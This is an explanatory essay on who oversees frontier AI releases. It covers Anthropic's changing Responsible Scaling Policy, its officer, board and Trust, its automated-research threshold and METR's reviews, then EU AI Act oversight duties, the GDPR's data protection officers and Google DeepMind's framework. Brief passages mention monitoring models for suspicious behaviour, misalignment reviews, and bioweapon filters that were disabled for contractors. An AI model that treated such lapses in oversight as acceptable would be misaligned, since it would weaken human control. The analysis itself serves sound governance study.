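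The draft and the internal criticism go to Amodei and the officer, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any development or release plans that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. Including the criticism is a useful safeguard because directors can see objections that Amodei and the officer rejected.

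The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after it is made. They must approve the report only when a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models have already created. This argument deserves extra scrutiny because every developer can make it at the same time by pointing to the others. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. The officer interprets the policy and so probably decides this, although requiring approval would limit the power of both the officer and the chief executive.

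Approving a report is also different from approving a release, because Anthropic can release a model between reports, with a shorter analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. The officer's general duty to approve deployment decisions should cover such a release, but the policy sets out no procedure for it. When Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between reports, it has to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

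The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between Amodei and the officer. On an ordinary reading, both must approve a report, so either can veto it. It is unclear whether a model would stay unreleased during a dispute, whether the board would break the tie, or whether Amodei could name a different officer. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to disclose a disagreement, so the public can't tell whether Kaplan has ever refused to approve a report.

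### The promise to pause

Until February 2026 the officer had a firmer rule to apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy set thresholds for what a model could do and matched them to levels of protection. If a model was about to reach a threshold before the matching protection was ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

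The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is much more likely.

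Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and listed some further plans. It turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic (2026) said the old scheme had not worked as it hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also done less than the company expected. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

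These reasons rest on the competition argument that also came up at OpenAI, which is that one company's caution may only help its less careful rivals. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer falls behind, it loses its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund report another reason, which bears directly on the officer. Under the old rule, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the rewrite replaced that threshold with a higher one. The timing fits a sceptic's view that Anthropic removed the rule just before it began to constrain the company, but it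 also fits the defence Anthropic would give, that a rule nobody could apply with confidence needed replacing.

Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, were at first mostly worried. The promise had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they doubt there would be the same outcry if Anthropic reported a high risk and released the model anyway. They also note that many people had thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. They eventually accepted the change, partly because they had never expected the company to pause and thought openness about that was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz is more critical, objecting that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, so everything depends on trusting the company.

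The competition argument is a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but a weaker reason to have no compulsory delay at all, since waiting a few days for the board to approve a dangerous model would hardly lose Anthropic the race. Williams and Freund propose a similar rule, which would require the board to sign off before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of ability.

### What a written rule gives the officer

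Suppose a new model can do most of Anthropic's research, but the security needed to stop a foreign state from stealing the model won't be ready for six months. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the officer had to show only that the model had crossed the threshold and that the security was missing. Amodei would then have needed the escape clause or a change to the policy to go ahead. Under version 3.4, the officer has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, and Amodei can reasonably reply that a rival will release something similar next month.

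| Situation | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards for a threshold aren't ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general duty to pause, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |
| A rival is going ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic may go ahead; the board and Trust must approve if this argument plays a major role |
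| Anthropic clearly leads with a model that can automate AI research | Same rule as in the first row | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Same rule as in the first row | Match them, and delay if necessary |

The officer can still refuse to approve, but without a rule to cite, he must set his own judgement against that of a colleague he has worked with for years. Junior ethics staff at other technology companies described a similar problem when no procedure required them to object. Kaplan risks far less by objecting than they did, but he has less to cite in support of a refusal than his predecessor had.

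The last two rows of the table do impose duties to delay, but both depend on strong evidence about what competitors are building in secret. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the duties apply. In April 2026 it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. This allows the officer to ask for a pause but doesn't strengthen his case for one.

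Under a firm rule, some of the argument is about whether a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic redefined its threshold for AI research in February, April and July 2026. Amodei and the officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Under the July change, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic says it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, which is a sensible aim. The change took effect a week before the cut-off date of the August risk report, in which the company had to judge whether it had met the threshold.

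Safeguards can also fail without anybody deciding to drop them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The old promise was in force for most of those eleven months, but the policy at the time allowed lighter protection for sufficiently trusted users, so the gap may not have violated the policy as written. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in the August report.

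### Staff reports and outside review

Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. They can choose between at least two recipients, the officer and an executive who doesn't report to him. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets an update every quarter. Anthropic promises to protect people who report from retaliation, and its contracts are not allowed to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The policy doesn't require a similar route to the board for a complaint about the chief executive, who presumably manages any executive who receives one.

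At least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance received the unredacted report, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change because some of the evidence had become highly sensitive and the company had grown. Two hundred readers of the full report are still a serious check on a misleading public version, provided some of them are willing to complain about a document their chief executive has approved.

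Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that meets the research threshold and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers then get an almost complete report and have 30 days to comment. They can publish criticism of anything except confidential details, but can't block a release. Their comments may come after the two executives have decided, though Anthropic wants to move the review earlier. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request a review of any report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request a review of the August report, and thinks it should request one next time.

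Anthropic had already asked the research group METR to review some reports voluntarily. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with an updated review. Outside criticism therefore seems to have changed what the company was prepared to say, although nothing suggests that it changed a decision about a model.

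Anthropic controlled the terms of these reviews. It could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They had seen only the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

### The Trust and the founders' votes

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the only body at Anthropic that could remove the people who make the decisions. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, it had five voting trustees and could elect one of the company's five directors, rising over time to three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The newest trustee is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, whose appointment Kahn reported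 in October (*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026).

A majority of directors could order Amodei to hold back a model, or replace him. This is much more power than any reviewer has, but the trustees could not use it quickly. They would have to learn of the danger, conclude that the directors were mishandling it and elect new ones, and a company can release a model in less time than that. The regular briefings that the policy has required since April 2026 help the trustees learn of dangers. Mowshowitz considers the Trust good for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

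According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Amodei and Kaplan, the two people who approve the risk reports, are both co-founders and so share in that vote. Amodei also sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs it.

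The founders can't outvote the Trust on the directors it elects. But as Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would run the company only after enough founders have left. Before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could reportedly end the arrangement (Fortune, 2026).

The founders' votes could help or hinder a cautious officer. New shareholders are more likely to complain about a delayed product than a hasty one, but under this structure they can't force the company to act on their complaints. The officer is therefore well protected from investors as long as the founders agree with him. If they don't, he needs the support of the directors chosen by the Trust.

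### The threshold in November 2026

The threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace, plausibly in large part because of AI's own contribution, and further acceleration is likely.

In the public version of its August report, which covered models as of July 15, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

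METR saw both versions and calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the public report understated the acceleration, since "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The numerical difference is tiny, but two was the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

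Amodei and the officer had to approve that report, and the version they received included the doubt. The policy doesn't say who approves the wording of the public version. At least 200 employees should have been able to compare the two versions, but it isn't known whether any of them objected. The public learned of the difference because an outside organisation had read the private report and Anthropic let that organisation publish its findings.

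METR also spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed staff about fifteen times. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that the company redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern when the subject is how to accelerate AI research,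 but the redactions leave the public unable to check the result.

Zinner compares three versions of the securities filing and shows that Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks. In the first, dated October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it said it had determined that the threshold was met, because of the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said that the model did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain.

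METR published its findings on November 5, between the second and third filings. Anthropic had conceded by November 2 that it was close, but METR had already spent months with the company's data, so the sequence doesn't show how much the outside review contributed. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The clearest public statement about an important safety threshold therefore came in a document written for investors. They can sue over misleading statements, but nobody can sue Anthropic merely for departing from a voluntary policy.

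### What followed, and who decided

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from theft;
- keep records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings;
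- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on all of this, subject to review by at least one independent expert body.

None of these requires a pause. Under the recommendations for the industry, which go further, a developer should make a strong argument that no malicious insider, not even the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treats this as an aim, not a condition for carrying on.

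The old policy would have put the officer in a stronger position. According to Williams and Freund, its highest threshold for AI research was also two years of progress in one year. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to put the matching safeguards in place, pause or invoke the escape clause. The comparison isn't exact, because the old threshold concerned what a model could do, while the November determination rests largely on models that don't exist yet. Even so, under the old policy an officer could have used that determination to demand that the safeguards be ready before the next model, whereas under version 3.4 he can use it to demand research projects, better records and a report.

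He would also be restraining the company's main strategy. Mowshowitz reads the securities filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On his reading, Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

The filing says Anthropic "made a determination" but doesn't name the person or body that made it. The officer interprets the policy, and he and Amodei decide on the risk reports, so the two of them probably made the determination together, perhaps with the board, which had a securities filing to consider. It isn't public whether the Trust took part or only heard about it afterwards.

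It is also uncertain whether Anthropic has to get an outside review. The detailed rules require one for a redacted report on a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not cross it. The company could argue that the duty hasn't started, even though it promised in its list of plans to get a review once the threshold is met. The officer has the power to settle that question, and the Trust could make it irrelevant by requesting a review. Anthropic says it is still evaluating what the determination implies, and its next risk report is due by February 2027.

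## European Union law: when overseers must have authority, and when they must stay independent

Anthropic wrote its own rules about who approves its risk assessments and can change them, but the European Union (EU) has put some rules about overseers into law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires organisations that use certain risky systems to give an overseer authority, but it has no rule to keep that person independent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, protects an overseer from her managers but gives her no power to stop anything.

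### The duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act classes two groups of systems as "high-risk": those used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, and those built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

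The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its results and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a result in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a stop function that is essential on a surgical robot may look different on software that sorts letters.

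Deployers are responsible for giving someone the authority to use a system's stop button. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give those people the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, broadly to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. This threshold is fairly low, because they need only have reason to think the system "may" present such a risk.

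### What "authority" leaves open

Neither article specifies the overseer's rank, department or reporting line. Nor does either stop managers from dictating an overseer's conclusions or protect the overseer's job if they dislike those conclusions. EU whistleblower law covers people who report breaches of the Act, which is narrower than protecting an overseer's everyday judgements. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated.

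The biggest gap is the word "authority", which could mean authority over single results or over the whole system. A junior clerk could easily have the first without the second. Elsewhere, the Act does provide a firm veto. When police use a high-risk system to identify a suspect from recorded images, they generally need authorisation from a court or a similar body, within 48 hours at the latest. If that body refuses, Article 26 requires the police to stop at once and delete the data.

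The vagueness elsewhere is understandable, because the same article covers both a small clinic and a national tax office, and requiring every overseer to be a director would make little sense in the clinic. But vague rules encourage superficial compliance. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that assume an organisation chart proves they have met the oversight duty, though a chart can show only whom the overseer reports to, not whether she can switch the system off.

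The Commission may still fill the gap through its guidelines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to add Article 26 to the subjects those guidelines must cover.

The same amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in the sensitive fields, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements.

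High-risk systems already on the market or in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Private companies have no such deadline, so one that keeps an old system largely unchanged might never have to comply.

### A recruiter who can reject a result but not the system

Suppose a logistics company buys software that scores job applicants and assigns one of its recruiters to oversee it. The vendor has trained her, and she can change any score she thinks is wrong. Only the IT department can take the software out of use, and it acts on orders from the head of recruitment, who needs to hire 300 drivers and warehouse staff before Christmas.

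After a few weeks the recruiter notices that the software marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. Most of them are women who stopped work to look after children. The company gets 2,000 applications a month and she has time to check about 100. She corrects the scores she sees, but the other 1,900 applicants keep the scores the software gave them.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists employment among the fields with the December 2027 date. If the company bought the software after that, the position would be roughly this:

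| Duty | Who owes it | Whether it is met |
|---|---|---|
| Let the overseer disregard or reverse a result | The vendor | Yes |
| Let the overseer interrupt the system | The vendor | Probably, if the software has a pause function, even though the company gave it only to IT. Doubtful if it has none |
| Assign oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support | The company | For single results, yes. For the pattern, only if someone else has that part of the job |
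| Suspend use if the system may present a risk | The company | Not until somebody takes the software out of use |

The third row is the most arguable. It would be a weak defence to say that she has all the authority the vendor's instructions call for because they ask only for someone to review scores. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, among other things, and nobody can do that here one applicant at a time. A better defence is that the Act requires oversight to be assigned to "persons", in the plural, so the company could leave single scores to the recruiter and give the human resources director the power to pause the software. The company would then have to show that the director knew about this power and had the training to use it.

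The duty to suspend the system falls on the company, not the recruiter, so her lack of authority to suspend it is not in itself a breach. It matters more how quickly her knowledge reaches someone who has that authority. The Act doesn't specify when an organisation "has reason to consider" that there is a risk, but it would be odd if a company could appoint someone to watch for problems and then claim not to know what she had found. If she reports the pattern promptly and the head of recruitment does nothing about it for months, the company has probably broken the law even though she has done her job.

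Her employer could remove most of the difficulty by letting her pause the software for two days while the human resources director decides what to do. The Act permits this but doesn't clearly require it.

### The data protection officer

The same company may well have a second overseer. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal data, including the large amount in job applications. The officer's position is almost the opposite of the recruiter's.

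*X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, sets out the relevant articles. The data protection officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Nobody may instruct her on how to do her work, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise her for doing it. These protections cover outside contractors as well as employees. She may have other duties, provided they don't create a conflict of interest.

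Her tasks are to inform and advise the organisation, to monitor whether it complies with data protection law and its own policies, and to deal with the supervisory authority, the public regulator. She also advises on the written assessment required before risky uses of data, but only "where requested". None of these tasks lets her block or suspend a system. In the terms used for the refund company, she can document, advise and escalate, and her position is unusually safe.

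Her contact with the regulator gives her more influence than the list suggests. Management can reject her advice, but it knows that the regulator can ban a use of data and will call her. This threat is less immediate than being able to switch the system off. A regulator could take months to act on the hiring software, and the Christmas jobs would be filled long before then.

So one company might have a recruiter who can change scores but has no protection from the head of recruitment, and a data protection officer who has that protection but can't change the scores.

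### Why the person who decides may not check

The X-FAB case was about an employee of the German company X-FAB Dresden, whom the judgment calls FC. He chaired the company's works council, the elected body that represents employees. In 2015 he also became data protection officer for X-FAB, its parent company and the other German subsidiaries. In December 2017, at the request of the state data protection regulator in Thuringia, the companies removed him as data protection officer. X-FAB argued that the two jobs were incompatible. FC sued and won in two German courts, and the Federal Labour Court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

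German law allows an employer to remove such an officer only for "just cause", even if the reason is unrelated to how she does the job. The CJEU accepted this extra protection, but a country may not protect an officer so strongly that the organisation can't remove one who is unqualified or who can no longer work independently because of a conflict of interest. Job security is meant to protect the officer's checks, so it isn't useful when she can't check properly.

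The Court then explained that the GDPR allows the officer to hold another job, provided there is no conflict of interest. She may not have tasks that would lead her to determine the "objectives and methods" of processing personal data, because she has to review them independently. If she had chosen to score applicants on gaps in employment, she would later have to judge whether her own choice was lawful. Even if she were honest, she might miss a problem because she had already persuaded herself that the scoring was a good idea.

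The judges left it to the national court to decide whether FC had such a conflict, because that depends on the organisation's structure and policies. Some roles conflict more obviously with a data protection officer's duties than chairing a works council does. Matheson's *Two hats, many clashes*, a law firm's commentary, gives the example of an officer who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer, and reports that this regularly happens in Irish and multinational businesses. According to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*, the Norwegian regulator closely followed similar reasoning when it imposed a fine of 4 million kroner.

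The rule applies only to data protection officers, but its reasoning extends easily to AI oversight roles. The same reasoning would be an objection to a chief scientist judging whether his own research is too dangerous, and to a US agency's chief AI officer both promoting AI and granting exemptions from the safety rules.

### Does the argument reach a power only to stop?

The Court objected to an independent overseer choosing what data are for and how to use them. Nobody asked it about a power to stop a system. The judgment therefore does not establish that an independent overseer must never have real power because using it would make her a decision-maker.

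An officer who can only suspend the hiring software makes neither choice, because the head of recruitment still decides what replaces it. She gains nothing if the replacement succeeds and has no design of her own to defend, so when she reviews it she is still checking somebody else's work. Banks make much the same distinction when they separate the people who build models from the reviewers who can restrict those models.

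In practice, a power to stop a system tends to grow into a say over its design. Suppose the officer agrees to lift the suspension once the vendor removes employment gaps from the scoring. The vendor does so, but the new version marks down older applicants instead. She now has to report a fault in something she helped to specify. Not using the power could also compromise her, because if she chose not to stop the software in March, she has a reason in June to play down what it did in between.

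The last worry also applies to advice. The GDPR already has the same person advise on a system and then monitor it, and an adviser who said the software was fine has the same motive to play down its faults later. If that conflict is acceptable, a power only to suspend the system doesn't seem much worse. The conflict becomes serious when the officer orders particular changes or approves a launch or restart, because she then shares responsibility for the system going ahead.

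A sensible division would let the officer suspend a system and leave repairing and restarting it to management. The weakness is that a manager could restart the software the next morning. To discourage this, the organisation could require written reasons for a restart, or give the decision to an executive with no hiring target.

A better objection to giving data protection officers this power, separate from conflicts of interest, is that no one in the organisation could overrule them. Nobody there may instruct an officer or punish her for doing her job, so if she could also halt any system that used personal data, she could close down much of a modern company. Such strong protection is easier to accept for someone who only advises. An overseer who can actually stop a system should probably be subject to some form of appeal, which brings some risk that the people hearing the appeal want the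 system back on.

### What the EU asks of the largest developers

The EU says more about how companies should be organised when they develop the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind chatbots, but it does so in a voluntary document. The AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to these models, for instance to public health or security. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to comply, but developers may show compliance by other means.

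Those that sign it promise to define who is responsible for these risks at every level of the company. They can presume that they have kept this promise if they divide the work as follows:

| Responsibility | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board or its equivalent, or another suitable independent body |
| Owning the risk, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the business that creates it, such as the head of research or of product |
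| Supporting and monitoring that work, including assessing the risks | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product |
| Giving assurance that it all works | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The last three rows are the three lines that banks use, with directors above them. The third row applies the X-FAB argument to AI safety, since the executive who assesses the risk can't also run the department that produces it. The Code makes exceptions for smaller companies.

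This rule is still looser than the GDPR's. The table describes a safe harbour, so a company can divide the work differently and argue that its arrangement suits it. A developer whose chief scientist also judged the risks could rely on the presumption only if it gave the monitoring job to a different executive as well.

The monitoring executive doesn't get a veto under this part of the Code either. The company must ensure that she has enough staff, money, information and computing power, a guarantee many ethics teams lack. The European Commission also lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk, such as staff being able to challenge decisions and facing no retaliation for giving the authorities information about systemic risks. But these are examples of what to aim for. If the head of product wants to release a model and the chief risk officer objects, the division of responsibilities doesn't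 settle whether the release goes ahead.

Before a company puts a model on the market, the Code requires it to write a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer be. The report must also describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The company normally sends it by the time of the launch, but if it is acting in good faith it can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 working days later.

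The duty to account for decisions to a regulator may be the most useful provision for an overseer inside the company. An executive who overrules her has to help write that account, and leaving out a serious objection would be risky. The company still sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, though.

### How Google DeepMind divides the work

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has published its own rules for severe risks in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The current version, dated April 17, defines levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The company tests a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. If the model reaches one of the most serious levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards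 are good enough.

The rules for accepting a risk repeatedly use the phrase "we assess" without naming the person or body that does the assessing. For low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, "the appropriate governance function" may allow the company to skip the full tests, but the word "appropriate" leaves open who decides. The April version added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, broadly welcomes the update but calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

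Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, is more specific about who decides. The Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The more senior AGI Futures Council "provides perspectives and recommendations" on long-term opportunities and risks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) The council's members are Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet.

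The body with the more senior members is therefore only advisory, while the forum has formal authority over releases. That isn't necessarily bad, because people close to the tests may understand them better than directors do. But the report doesn't cover who sits on the forum, whether research and product managers have a majority, or who can overrule it. Its description would fit a forum of safety specialists, but also one of product managers, which wouldn't be much of a check on releases.

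The council does not fit well in the first row of the table of the Code's roles, because it mixes directors with the managers they are supposed to oversee and covers scientific "moonshots" as well as safety. Google may have given the supervisory job to another committee of directors. The public documents are better evidence that somebody approves releases than that the approver is independent of the people who want the releases.

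The framework also limits what a refusal would stop. If a model could help people do serious harm, the company must show that its safeguards against misuse are adequate before releasing it outside the company, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For models that can speed up AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development. Protection against theft is a separate condition that applies earlier. So the approval works mostly as a final check, much like the OpenAI committee's power.

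When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may also use the "marginal risk" argument by comparing its model with what other companies already offer. Anthropic's policy requires board approval when this argument plays a major role, but Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk don't.

### Where enforcement stands

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. It can now demand information, get access to a model and have it recalled, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A recall order can stop a model, and no chief executive can override it, but it is slow and comes from outside the company after the model is already on the market.

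The July amendment strengthened the AI Office. The Office, rather than a national authority, will usually supervise a system based on a general-purpose model if the same company or group builds both. Under new EU rules, its inspectors can enter business premises, examine records and ask staff for explanations on the spot. A company that ignores a decision faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. By questioning staff, inspectors could find out whether an overseer objected and what happened next, which outsiders have rarely been able to learn about any of these companies.

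National authorities will supervise most organisations that only use high-risk systems, including the logistics company. Until December 2027, they can't enforce the duties to give overseers authority and to suspend a risky system. The recruiter depends on her employer until then to give her a way to stop the software, though discrimination and data protection law already apply to what it does.
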